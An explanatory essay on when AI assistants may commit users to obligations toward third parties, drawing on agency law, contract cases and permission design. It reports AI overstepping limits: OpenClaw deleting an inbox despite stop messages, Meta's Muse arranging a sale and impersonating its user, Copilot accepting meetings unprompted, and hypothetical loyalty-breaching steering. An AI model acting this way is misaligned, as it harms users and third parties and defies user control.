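# When an AI assistant may commit its principal to obligations toward other people

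## What it means for an assistant to commit someone

An AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks for a person as well as answering questions. It can read and send mail, edit a calendar, book things and pay for them. People already use assistants to get a dinner reservation, plan a trip or organise an inbox, according to AP's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). Some of these tasks create a commitment, which means they give someone else a legal, moral or social claim on the person the assistant works for. The practical problem is deciding which commitments an assistant may make on its own and which need that person's consent first.

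Suppose a user asks an assistant to "sort out Thursday's dinner with the Lees" and then puts the phone away. The assistant might write to the Lees and propose eight o'clock. If they offer to cook instead, it might accept and say that the user will bring dessert. If they prefer a restaurant that requires a deposit for a table of four, it might pay the deposit. It will probably also add the dinner to the user's calendar.

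The principal is the person who typed the request. The assistant acts for her, and she ends up with the obligation. The Lees and the restaurant are third parties. These terms come from agency law, the law about people who act for others. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer scientists have mostly worked with two parties, the program and whoever gives it an objective, while agency law has three. The third party is easy to forget when the only measure of success is whether the user got what she asked for.

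| Act | What the principal then owes | To whom | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing eight o'clock | To keep the evening free until they answer, and to come if they say yes | The Lees | Social, then moral |
| Accepting the invitation | To come, or to cancel in good time | The Lees | Moral and social |
| Promising dessert | The dessert | The Lees | Moral |
| Paying the deposit | To turn up or lose the money, depending on the terms | The restaurant | Legal |
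| Adding the dinner to her calendar | Nothing | Nobody | None |

In the model that the computer scientist Munindar Singh gives in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, proposing a time to the Lees can create a commitment, even though it reads like a question. Each commitment has a debtor, who must do something, and a creditor, to whom the debtor must answer for it. An offer creates a conditional commitment with the sender as debtor, and once the condition comes true, the debtor must perform or be in violation. The Lees can therefore complete the deal with one word, and the assistant has no later chance to stop and check. The assistant could avoid this by asking which evenings suit them and noting that the principal still has to confirm.

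Singh also separates social commitments from internal ones, which are an agent's own settled plans. The calendar entry is internal, so the principal can delete it without giving anyone grounds for complaint. The debtor in a social commitment may cancel it, but only the creditor can release the debtor from it. A debtor who cancels after the condition has come true has not complied. The creditor need not be the person who benefits. If the assistant tells the Lees that the principal will collect Mrs Lee's mother on the way, the Lees can release the principal from that commitment, even though the ride is for the mother.

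### Legal, moral and social claims

The deposit is the clearest legal case. Whether it binds the principal depends on actual authority (what the agent reasonably believes the principal has allowed) or apparent authority (what the third party reasonably infers from the principal's own conduct). If the assistant accepts dinner with the Lees and the principal doesn't come, the Lees could not sue, but the principal would still have let them down. The English Court of Appeal drew a similar distinction in *Balfour v Balfour* (1919). A husband working in Ceylon had promised his wife £30 a month while she stayed in England on medical advice. The marriage later broke down, she sued for the money, and she lost on appeal. Lord Justice Atkin reasoned that some agreements never become contracts because the parties do not intend legal consequences, and one of his examples was an offer and acceptance of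 hospitality. Lord Justice Warrington nevertheless described the husband as "bound in honour" to pay for as long as he could.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) contrasts the obligation to keep a promise with the duty not to harm, which people owe to everyone. A promisor takes on the obligation voluntarily and owes the promised act only to the person who received the promise. Philosophers disagree about where the obligation comes from. Thomas Scanlon traces it to deliberately giving someone an assurance they want. Judith Jarvis Thomson treats a promise as an invitation to rely on the promised act when making plans. Stephen Darwall holds that obligations of this kind can arise without any explicit agreement, such as by accepting an invitation.

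None of these philosophers had assistants in mind, and their accounts fit the case awkwardly. Scanlon's principle starts from a promisor who "voluntarily and intentionally" leads someone to expect an act. A principal who first hears about the dessert on Thursday afternoon did not do this, so on a strict reading she never promised. Yet the Lees had a message from her account and made no dessert of their own. She still seems to owe them something, because she set the assistant to work in her name and is the person best placed to correct the misunderstanding in time. At the least she owes them a prompt correction. If she had told the assistant to agree to whatever the Lees suggested, the promise would be hers in the ordinary way.

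Social claims are even looser. If the assistant suggests a date and then doesn't follow up, the principal has broken no promise, but the Lees may think her rude. If they cook for her, they may expect an invitation in return. Nobody can enforce these expectations, but ignoring them hurts the principal's standing with people she knows, and an assistant may have no way to see that harm.

### Why the third party's reliance matters

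An assistant can do serious damage without committing anyone to an obligation. Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog an account by a user of OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on the user's own computer. The user had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting the inbox without doing so. It continued despite several messages telling it to stop, and the user had to run to the machine to halt it. The deletion was unauthorised, but it gave no outsider a claim on the user, and if the mail can be restored from the trash, the matter is mostly resolved.

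Matt Robb used Muse, the personal assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, to handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace, where people sell second-hand goods. According to *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026), Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that anyone was coming. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) rightly treats the episode as a warning about privacy, but Muse also made a commitment to the buyer on Robb's behalf. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, the buyer had driven over with his wife and daughter, and when he wrote from outside the building he received the reply "Yep I'm here!"

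In late September Meta was still investigating, and Sood found it unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used authority Robb had already given. The answer matters a good deal for deciding who was at fault, but not for the buyer, who made the trip either way and can't get the afternoon back. A principal can repair a mistake that stays private, but once a third party has acted on a commitment, some of the harm falls on someone who had no say in how the principal set up the assistant.

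Riedl and Desai give a wider reason to protect that reliance: if principals could keep the bargains they liked and disown the others, third parties would stop dealing with agents, and principals would lose the use of them. Their example of a broken relationship is the restaurant reservation bot, which books tables and resells them. When nobody turns up, the restaurant has an empty table and no customer to pursue. Unauthorized purchases are in some ways easier to deal with, because a bank or card company can often reverse the payment, but no institution does the same for a "yes" sent to the Lees.

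### Overreach and over-asking

An assistant can misjudge the limits of its authority in two ways. One is overreach, which means doing something the principal did not authorise, whether or not harm follows. An assistant that promises dessert on its principal's behalf without being asked has overreached even if she happens to have a cake in the freezer. Overreach leaves the principal with an obligation she did not choose, and if she does not meet it, the third party bears the loss.

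Authorisation extends beyond the literal words of a request. Riedl and Desai describe a principal who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a carrier. The agent may pick one, because the authority to do so comes with the errand. Likewise, a request to sort out dinner with the Lees surely includes permission to write to them. But an agent with a limit of $100 who spends $150 has exceeded their authority.

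An assistant that stopped to check even that would be over-asking, which means stopping for consent when the principal would have wanted it to go ahead. Over-asking causes delays. If the principal is in a meeting, the question waits on her phone and the table goes to someone else. It also wears down her attention, though the evidence for this comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding tool approve 97% of its permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after fifty or more prompts.

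Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most such prompts with an automated check, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Most of the commands that users approve are probably safe anyway, and "Shall I tell the Lees yes?" is easier to judge than a line of code. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the tool proposes, which suggests that people do read a question when it comes rarely and concerns something they care about. If so, asking too often is risky as well as annoying, because a principal who has approved forty trivial messages is likely to approve the forty-first even if it commits them to a non-refundable deposit.

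### Four features of the act

What should tip an assistant towards asking? Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, built a set of test scenarios around four candidates, many of them in pairs that differ in one feature only. One feature is whether the user requested the act. The same calendar edit may follow "Move Project Sync to 3 PM", or it may follow a request merely to review tomorrow's calendar and report any conflicts. Another is what is at stake, meaning how costly a mistake would be. The remaining two are whether anyone can undo the act and whether other people will see the result. Moving a file to the trash, where it stays recoverable for thirty days, differs from deleting it permanently even if the user's words were the same. (The language models in the test responded to the four features very unequally.)

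The dinner example shows that these features can vary independently. The principal asked for a message to the Lees but not for dessert. A $20 deposit is a smaller stake than a $400 one, but either may be refundable until Wednesday and lost after that. For commitments, though, being hard to undo and affecting other people tend to go together. A commitment by definition reaches at least one other person, and it becomes hard to undo largely because that person has seen it and made plans.

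The kind of software an assistant uses is a poor guide to whether its actions commit the principal. A calendar entry that only the principal can see is hers alone, but when the assistant moves a meeting with six attendees, it is asking each of them to accept a new time.

### Asking for permission and asking for a fact

An assistant may stop and ask because it lacks a fact or because it lacks permission. If it is told to archive the final report and finds two files with the same name in different folders, it can ask which one the user means. Before permanently deleting a file, it may need to ask for permission even when it knows everything about the file. Pochampally, who gives both examples, separates the two reasons because they call for different remedies.

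The assistant might not know whether the principal means the Lees next door or the Lees from work. It could perhaps find out by looking through old messages, but it can't learn that way whether she is willing to pay the $80 deposit for the table, unless she has already said so. If she answers "the ones next door," the assistant knows whom to write to but still doesn't know whether she will pay the deposit.

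### The range of defaults

A default determines what the assistant does when the principal has said nothing about a particular act. The most permissive default lets the assistant act without telling the principal. *How to get Copilot to stop automatically accepting your manager's meetings?* (Koskela, 2026) deals with a small example in Outlook, Microsoft's mail and calendar program, though Koskela did not know whether anyone else had the problem. Each time Copilot accepts a meeting, it informs the manager that the employee will attend, and the employee may not know.

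The assistant can also act and then report, for example by accepting the Lees' invitation and telling the principal at once. The Lees may still rely on the acceptance, but for less time, since she can withdraw before anyone has bought food. Users also value reports in themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that they care whether an act matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

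More cautiously, the assistant can ask for confirmation, which means showing the principal one specific act and going ahead only if she says yes. Or it can refuse and leave the act to her. Designers do not always offer all these options. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gave participants the choices "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never", with no separate option to act and then report. A principal who picks the automatic setting for small, necessary fees has given standing authority, which is consent in advance to a class of acts within stated limits.

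An earlier wording of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, its standing instructions, lets the assistant work freely inside the user's own files but requires it to ask before sending an email or doing "anything that leaves the machine". The newer OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* lets it do anything the user asked for, including sending messages in the user's name, and requires it to ask only before outbound acts the user did not request. Under the earlier rule, the assistant would have to ask before writing to the Lees at all. Under the newer one, it may write to them without asking, and whether it may also promise them dessert depends on how much "sort out" covers.

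## How the law decides what a human agent may promise

Courts had to decide how much an instruction like "sort out" covers long before people gave such instructions to computers. In the United States, the rules come mostly from decided cases and differ somewhat between states. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the standard summary. Because the Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, its Restatements are not statutes, but courts and state legislatures rely on this one. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, accepts this but argues that the Restatement's rules do not suit AI.

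Under section 1.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, agency begins when one person (the principal) shows another (the agent) that she wants him to act on her behalf and under her control, and he agrees. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning he must put her interests ahead of his own. The law applies several separate tests to decide whether his promises to outsiders bind her.

Suppose Dana employs a human assistant, Tom, and asks him to arrange a dinner for twelve in December at about £600. In the first case, he signs a restaurant's booking form for £640. In the second, he signs for £1,500. In the third, he books the £640 dinner and then, at the restaurant's suggestion, agrees to the same dinner in each of the next four years, which adds £2,560.

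### Actual authority

Under section 2.01, an agent's reasonable belief gives him actual authority only if it rests on something the principal has said or done. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a teaching text, gives the example of an administrative assistant in a bike shop who reads in a trade magazine that shop owners like their assistants to fetch coffee. He buys a $5 coffee on the owner's account. He probably had no actual authority to buy it, because the idea came from the magazine and not from the owner.

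Under Section 2.02, an agent's authority covers what the principal's words designate or imply, plus whatever is "necessary or incidental" to achieving her objectives. If the agent knows what she means by a phrase, that meaning governs; otherwise, the phrase means what a reasonable person in his position would take it to mean in context.

At £640 the dinner costs about £53 a head instead of £50. "About £600" has to leave some room, and £640 probably falls within it, so the contract binds Dana and Tom owes nobody anything. The answer would change if Tom knew from last year that Dana means £600 at most when she says "about £600". It would also change if she had set a firm limit, because an agent who exceeds one has to pay the excess himself, according to Riedl and Desai.

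Tom can also do the small things that go with booking a table, such as choosing the menu and accepting the restaurant's ordinary cancellation terms. Incidental acts can have serious consequences. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) reports a case in which homeowners hired roofers to buy and fit shingles. The manufacturer had printed its terms on the packaging, including a clause that sent disputes to private arbitration instead of court. The roofers opened the packages, and the court held the homeowners to the clause because accepting the terms was part of buying the shingles and the roofers' notice of them counted as the homeowners' own.

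A 2009 Nebraska case, which Open Casebook reprints, had the opposite result. Frank Koricic took his mother to a nursing home and, with her agreement, went to the office to sign whatever her admission required. The papers included an arbitration agreement marked as optional. The state's supreme court held that he had authority to sign the admission papers but not the arbitration agreement, because she could have moved in without it.

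Both disputes were about arbitration, but the outcome of each depended on whether the agent could have done the errand without agreeing to arbitrate. The same test distinguishes the terms Tom has to accept to get a table from the optional box that enrols Dana in a dining club. A principal can always authorise the agent to sign an optional document too. In a Pennsylvania case from 2014, a blind man told a nurse that his wife should sign his admission papers, and he stayed in the room while she did. The court found that she had express authority to sign the arbitration agreement included in those papers.

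Tom has no actual authority for the £1,500 dinner, because two and a half times the stated budget is well beyond "about". Open Casebook gives a more extreme example, in which an assistant sent out with $5 for a coffee buys a $12,000 espresso machine. Tom also has no actual authority for the yearly booking. Each later dinner is at a price Dana would accept, but she asked for one dinner, and he didn't need to promise four more to get it.

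Under section 3.09, actual authority can also end without the principal saying anything, if circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer want the act. If Tom hears that most of the guests are stuck abroad, he can't go ahead just because nobody has cancelled his instructions.

### Apparent authority

Dana may still have to pay for a dinner she never authorised. Apparent authority, in section 2.03, depends on what her own conduct led the restaurant to believe, so what she and Tom said to each other in private doesn't matter here.

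In another Open Casebook example, the owner of a petrol station allows an employee, Paul, to sell fuel but not car-care products. The owner then tells a customer, "Paul can help you with anything you need." If Paul sells her two air fresheners, the sale probably binds the owner, but a sale of the station and its land probably wouldn't, because no sensible customer would take the remark that far. A stranger who wears a uniform he bought online can't bind the owner to anything, because the owner did nothing to suggest that he worked there.

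Suppose Dana had rung the restaurant and said, "Tom is handling our Christmas dinner and will settle everything with you." If £125 a head is an ordinary price there, the restaurant can hold her to the £1,500. Tom has broken his duty under section 8.09 to stay within his actual authority, and Dana can claim the overspend, roughly £900, from him. If the restaurant had only Tom's word that he could spend what he liked, it has no claim on Dana, because an agent can't create apparent authority by his own statements. Even the phone call would not cover the yearly booking, because "our Christmas dinner" sounds like one dinner.

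The principal's conduct can include giving the agent a job title, a business card or an email signature, which Riedl and Desai count among the signs on which a third party may rely. But senior employees do not always have the power to contract. Singapore Law Watch gives the example of a finance manager who may have no authority to enter into transactions for the company.

A private change of mind doesn't protect the principal either. If Dana withdraws Tom's instructions on Monday and he signs on Tuesday, a restaurant that has heard nothing can still rely on what she told it earlier, because under section 3.11 apparent authority lasts as long as the third party's belief remains reasonable. Section 2.05 can also make Dana liable for staying silent if she knows about a mistake and doesn't take reasonable steps to correct it. For example, she might never have rung the restaurant, but see its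 confirmation of the £1,500 dinner and ignore it while the restaurant turns other parties away.

### Ratification

Dana can also decide afterwards that she wants the dinner. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes the definition of ratification in section 4.01, "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The act then takes effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority.

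DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter, explains in *Ratification* that the principal must know all the material facts and that her consent must concern a specific act. DeMott gives the example of a Colorado lawyer who settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without authority, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that the state bar keeps for such cases. The other driver's insurer then argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking this money. The court held that taking it did not clearly amount to ratification and that the facts needed further investigation.

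So if Tom reports only "all booked" and Dana answers "great", she hasn't accepted the £1,500 price, but she would have if he had told her the price and she had said "fine, they're good clients". Silence normally doesn't count as acceptance, but if she has paid similar bills from this restaurant before without complaint, the restaurant may reasonably take her silence as a yes. Going to the dinner when she knows the price would also suggest that she accepts it.

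Ratification works well for principals. DeMott compares it to an option, a right to take up a deal later if it still looks attractive. Suppose the restaurant raises its price to £800 next year. Dana can ratify the yearly booking and dine for £640. If a competitor offers the same dinner for £500, she can leave the booking unratified and go there, although the restaurant may have turned away another party while it waited. The imbalance would be worse if she could ratify the booking only for the years that suited her. Legal systems differ in how far they restrict the principal's choice in order to protect the third party.

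If ratification always ended a principal's claims against her agent, Dana would lose hers against Tom by accepting the £1,500 dinner, even though she accepted it only because cancelling on eleven clients would be worse. According to DeMott, the law tends to soften that effect.

### The agent's warranty of authority

If Dana hasn't authorised the £1,500 dinner, said anything to the restaurant or ratified the booking, the restaurant has no contract with her, but it can claim its loss from Tom. By signing on her behalf, he implicitly promised that he had the power to do so, and section 6.10 makes him liable if he didn't, however honest and careful he was. *Collen v Wright*, an English case of 1857, established the rule. A land agent had signed a farm lease for someone who had not given him authority, and he was liable even without negligence.

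The agent may never have meant to make this promise. According to the New York Court of Appeals (1929), courts imply it as a "device" for placing on him the loss that arises because there is no contract with the principal. If the restaurant would have made £500 from the evening and can't fill the table, Tom owes it £500. The Florida District Courts of Appeal (1970), quoting the previous Restatement, make exceptions where the agent has made clear that he does not vouch for his authority or the third party knows that he has none.

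| What Tom signs | What Dana says to the restaurant | Who answers to the restaurant | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £640 dinner | Nothing | Dana, for £640 | Nobody has one |
| £1,500 dinner | "Tom will settle everything" | Dana, for £1,500 | Tom, if Dana recovers the extra £900 from him |
| £1,500 dinner | Nothing | Tom, for the lost £500 | Tom, or the restaurant if he can't pay |
| £1,500 dinner | "Fine", once she knows the price | Dana, for £1,500 | Dana, unless she keeps a claim against Tom |
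| Four more dinners at £640 | "Tom is handling our Christmas dinner" | Tom, for profit lost on evenings it can't fill | Tom, or the restaurant if he can't pay |

### Acts that need express consent

Under the rules described so far, the more the principal asks for, the more the agent may do. For example, a department store's general manager can hire clerks although nobody expressly told him he could (Rasmusen, 2004). But for some acts the law does not infer consent, even when the agent has very wide powers.

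One such act is a deal in which the agent has a personal interest. If the restaurant offers Tom a free weekend for bringing the party there, section 8.02 forbids him to take it without Dana's consent. Under section 8.06, her consent counts only if he tells her every fact that would reasonably affect her judgement. She must also agree either to this deal or to a specified type of deal that she could expect to come up in his work, so telling him to "do whatever you think best" isn't enough.

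The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that American states can adopt, has a longer list. A power of attorney is a document that appoints someone to manage another person's affairs. If it gives the agent authority to do everything the principal could do, he may read and answer her mail, make contracts on terms he finds agreeable, and sell or mortgage her land. Under section 201 he still may not do any of the following unless the document expressly allows it:

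- make a gift
- create, change or end a trust
- change who will receive a benefit, or who takes jointly owned property when one owner dies
- give up the principal's right to a survivor's pension
- exercise powers that the principal holds on behalf of others
- pass his own authority on to someone else

States may add refusing an inheritance to the list. According to the official comment, acts are listed because they put the principal's property, and her plans for it after her death, at risk. The amount of money doesn't matter. An agent with general authority may sell a $400,000 house but may not give a nephew $500, because the principal at least receives the price of the house in return. If the agent makes a mistake in changing the beneficiary of her life insurance, it may be discovered only after she has died and can't correct it.

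By contrast, article 1988 of the French Civil Code limits a mandate worded in general terms to acts of administration. Criminocorpus' *Code civil* (2023) reproduces the article in its original 1804 version. The agent needs an express mandate to sell or mortgage property, or to perform any other "act of ownership" in the translation in French Business Law's *Article 1988 of the French Civil Code*. French Business Law's *Article 1155 of the French Civil Code* has a similar rule for representatives in general, but under it a general power also covers acts that preserve property, and a specific power also covers acts incidental to it. If the agent exceeds the power given, article 1998 binds the principal only if she ratifies the act, expressly or tacitly.

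The house sale therefore falls within general authority under the American model law and outside it in France. The two laws differ on which acts are too dangerous to authorize in general words, but both identify them by type. This is a useful precedent for writing an AI assistant's standing instructions, because a spending limit would not stop the assistant from giving away its principal's spare concert tickets or delegating her errand to another company's software. The American list covers both gifts and delegation.

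### Implied authority and value alignment

Riedl and Desai argue that lawyers and computer scientists have been working on the same problem. A principal can't spell out everything an agent should and shouldn't do, just as a programmer can't write an objective that rules out every unwanted action. The law fills the gap with implied authority, the part of actual authority that the agent reasonably infers. Computer science uses value alignment, which means making a system act according to human values when its instructions don't cover a situation. Developers of language models mostly aim for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They train a model first on examples of preferred answers and then on ratings of its own answers, and Riedl and Desai expect this training to make it better at inferring what a user left unsaid.

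The parallel is helpful up to a point. The yearly booking could pass all three tests, since it saves Dana trouble next year, involves no lie and hurts nobody. It is wrong only because she asked for one dinner. Actual authority has to come from the particular principal. A model's sense of what employers usually like comes from its training, so the model is in a similar position to the assistant with the trade magazine. General knowledge can help it interpret an instruction, but it still needs the instruction.

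Riedl and Desai find two larger gaps. The first concerns loyalty. A user might ask for an item under $500, and the assistant might find it at $450 and at $425 but buy the more expensive one because the company that operates the assistant has an arrangement with that seller. The purchase is within budget, and the user may never learn that they could have saved $25. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, but an assistant can do it while following its instructions correctly, because developers typically rank the operator's instructions above the user's.

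The second gap is disclosure to third parties. When Tom says that he is booking for Dana, the restaurant can judge whether she is likely to pay. If he doesn't mention her, the law lets the restaurant treat Tom as its customer and sue him for the bill. When an AI assistant hides its principal, the restaurant can't judge whether that person is likely to pay, and it can't sue the assistant. Riedl and Desai want developers to treat disclosure as part of honesty, and to train assistants to be loyal to the user except where that would break the law.

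### Whether software can be an agent at all

On a strict reading, the comparison fails because an AI assistant doesn't meet the legal definition of an agent. Section 1.01 defines agency as a relationship between two persons, and Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, concludes that a machine or computer program can't be an agent even when it serves as an intermediary. The definition also requires an agent to agree to act for someone, which a machine or program can't do.

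These objections bear more on what an agent owes than on whether the principal must keep the bargain. Apparent authority depends on what Dana did and what the restaurant reasonably believed, and neither changes if Tom is a program. Actual authority depends partly on the agent's belief, but section 2.02 of the Restatement measures that belief against a reasonable person in the agent's position, and a court could apply the same test to an instruction typed to an assistant. Under section 3.05, any person can ordinarily affect a principal's legal relations, and the agent's own capacity matters only to his own duties and liabilities. The Restatement's word is still "person", so applying these rules to an AI assistant is argument by analogy. Statutes on electronic agents and court decisions about software reach some of the same results in other ways.

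Ratification is harder to apply to software. The American Law Institute reports that in the Ninth Circuit case, which concerned an unlawful text-message advertisement, a company could not ratify an act when the supposed agent was not an agent. If software can never be an agent, Dana's "fine" may not ratify what her assistant did. It might still create a new agreement with the restaurant, but that agreement would start from the day she said it.

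The main concern in *Agents Aren't Agents* is loyalty. The company that trains a model, the company that hosts it, the developer who builds a product on it and the user all shape what it does, so it can't serve the user alone. The paper also warns that an assistant that did serve only the user would become a henchman that carries out illegal orders, but section 8.09 obliges an agent to follow only lawful instructions. An assistant that refuses to help with a fraud is therefore no less loyal than Tom would be if he refused. The paper's objection is much stronger against commercial steering, such as the hidden $25, which has nothing to do with safety.

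The analogy between human agents and AI assistants fails at the warranty of authority, because a program has no money to pay the restaurant's £500 and the threat of having to pay can't make it careful. Human agents often can't pay either, and the law of agency still works. But the risk of having to pay gives Tom a reason to ring Dana before he signs for £1,500.

*Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the company providing the service, which is fully responsible for what its software does. It adds that providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability and keep users out of court. The restaurant may be helped by never having accepted those terms, but it would still have to persuade a court that the provider had vouched for the assistant's authority. If the restaurant can't do that, and Dana did nothing to suggest that the assistant could spend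 so much, the restaurant bears the £500 itself. The assistant could have prevented this by telling the restaurant that the booking was subject to Dana's approval.

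## Air Canada's chatbot and contracts made by software

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline denied responsibility for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to the website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people who travel because a close relative has died. The chatbot answered that passengers who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not consider requests after the trip.

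Moffatt bought a one-way ticket for CA$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for CA$845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned applying for it afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline offered a $200 coupon instead of a refund, and Moffatt did not accept it.

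Air Canada told the tribunal that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure. It also relied on its tariff, which contains its contract terms, but never produced the relevant part. Finally, it argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was as responsible for its answers as for any static page. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

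Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation. This requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a loss that follows. The tribunal awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (The tribunal made two slips of ten dollars in its sums, both at Moffatt's expense. On its own figures the difference is $670.88.)

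### Misstatement and authority

The tribunal treated the chatbot's answer as Air Canada's own careless statement about its policy. It did not consider whether the chatbot had apparent authority to offer a refund, and it did not find that the airline had agreed to give one. It therefore did not decide that a company must keep its chatbot's promises.

Contract and careless misstatement lead to nearly the same sum in Moffatt's case, but in other cases the sums can differ widely. Suppose a car dealer's chatbot offers a $30,000 car for $15,000, and a customer spends $40 on a train to collect it. If the offer binds the dealer, she can claim the car at half price or the $15,000 she would have saved. If she can claim only for careless misstatement, she may get little more than her train fare, because those damages put her in the position she would have been in without the false information. A dealer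 who had tested the chatbot thoroughly might owe her nothing for misstatement, but taking care is no defence to a claim for breach of contract. An absurdly low price would weaken either claim, because she would have to show that it was reasonable to believe it.

The ruling is also a poor guide to cases involving a private person's assistant. Rivers found a duty of care because Air Canada was selling a service to a consumer. If an assistant carelessly tells the Lees that a restaurant has parking, it is far from clear that the assistant's principal owes them that duty.

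The decision also carries little weight as a precedent. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, as the law firm Lerners explains. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list on private law, Hedley called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar disputes to follow. The result still seems right on the facts, because the airline chose to put the chatbot in front of customers and only the airline could correct it.

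### Whose knowledge counts when software trades

Some rules of contract law depend on what a party knew when the contract was made. If software made the contract, a court has to decide which person's knowledge counts. Nobody had to do this in Moffatt's case, but the Singapore Court of Appeal did in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which automated trades in Bitcoin and Ether had gone through at what Asia Law Network reports was 250 times the normal market rate. Quoine reversed the trades on its own initiative, and B2C2, the trader that lost by the reversal, sued.

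One of the issues was unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release a party who entered a contract by mistake, but only if the other side knew of the mistake at the time. B2C2's side of the trades was handled by software with no person watching, so the court looked to the programmer's knowledge. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, it asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a party acting under a mistake would accept the program's offer, and whether the programmer had acted to take advantage of this. The trial court had considered only what the programmer knew when writing the software. The Court of Appeal extended the period up to the moment of the contract, so a programmer who later learns of a fault and leaves the program running can't rely on having been unaware of it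 when writing the software.

The argument from mistake failed, so the absurd price was not enough to undo the trades. The doctrine required a mistake about a term of the contracts, and the majority held that the traders on the other side had instead been wrong about how the platform worked. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that the majority upheld Quoine's liability for reversing the trades.

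The court's method suits a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, so its programmer can work out in advance which offers it will make. An AI assistant built on a language model may bargain over wine glasses even though its developer never thought about them, and the user may not see the offer until after the assistant has made it. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the question of whose state of mind should count in such cases. The user is the obvious candidate, since she chose the task and may have seen earlier results. But if courts consider only what she knew, and not what she should have known, she benefits from never looking.

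### The American rule: the user's tool

Legislators had provided for contracts between machines long before either dispute. Every American state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms, and an electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. According to the official comment, the intention needed for a contract comes from programming the machine and putting it to use.

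The drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool, not an agent in the sense of agency law, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They foresaw programs that could learn and rewrite their own instructions, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition if such programs appeared.

When software oversteps, it matters whether the law treats it as a tool or an agent. The comment to section 9, on attribution, gives two purchase orders as examples. An employee types the buyer's name on one "pursuant to authority", and a computer programmed to order stock within set parameters issues the other. Both orders are attributed to the buyer. But the employee's order depends on his authority, and Tom's £1,500 dinner did not bind Dana when she had told the restaurant nothing. For the computer, the drafters' general rule is that a machine's actions bind its user whether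 or not anyone reviewed them. A principal could therefore have less protection against a program's mistake than against the same mistake by a human assistant. She can still argue that the order does not bind her, because section 9 leaves an order's effect to its context and to other law.

The Act has its own narrow rule on errors in section 10. It covers an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 1,000 when she means 100. She can escape the order if the seller's system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, provided she tells the seller promptly, returns or destroys what she received as instructed, and has not benefited from it. Sellers can't contract out of this rule, but they can avoid it by showing a confirmation screen, which the drafters wanted to encourage.

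The rule does not cover errors that an electronic agent makes. The general law of mistake governs those, unless the parties agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error and only one of them used it. A confirmation screen is also much less useful when the buyer's assistant reads it, since an assistant that has misunderstood the order will probably confirm it.

### The United Nations model law: attribution and surprise

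The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for states that want to enact it. Like the American Act, the Model Law prevents courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed the system's actions. It also covers systems whose output varies unpredictably, and its drafters had AI in mind.

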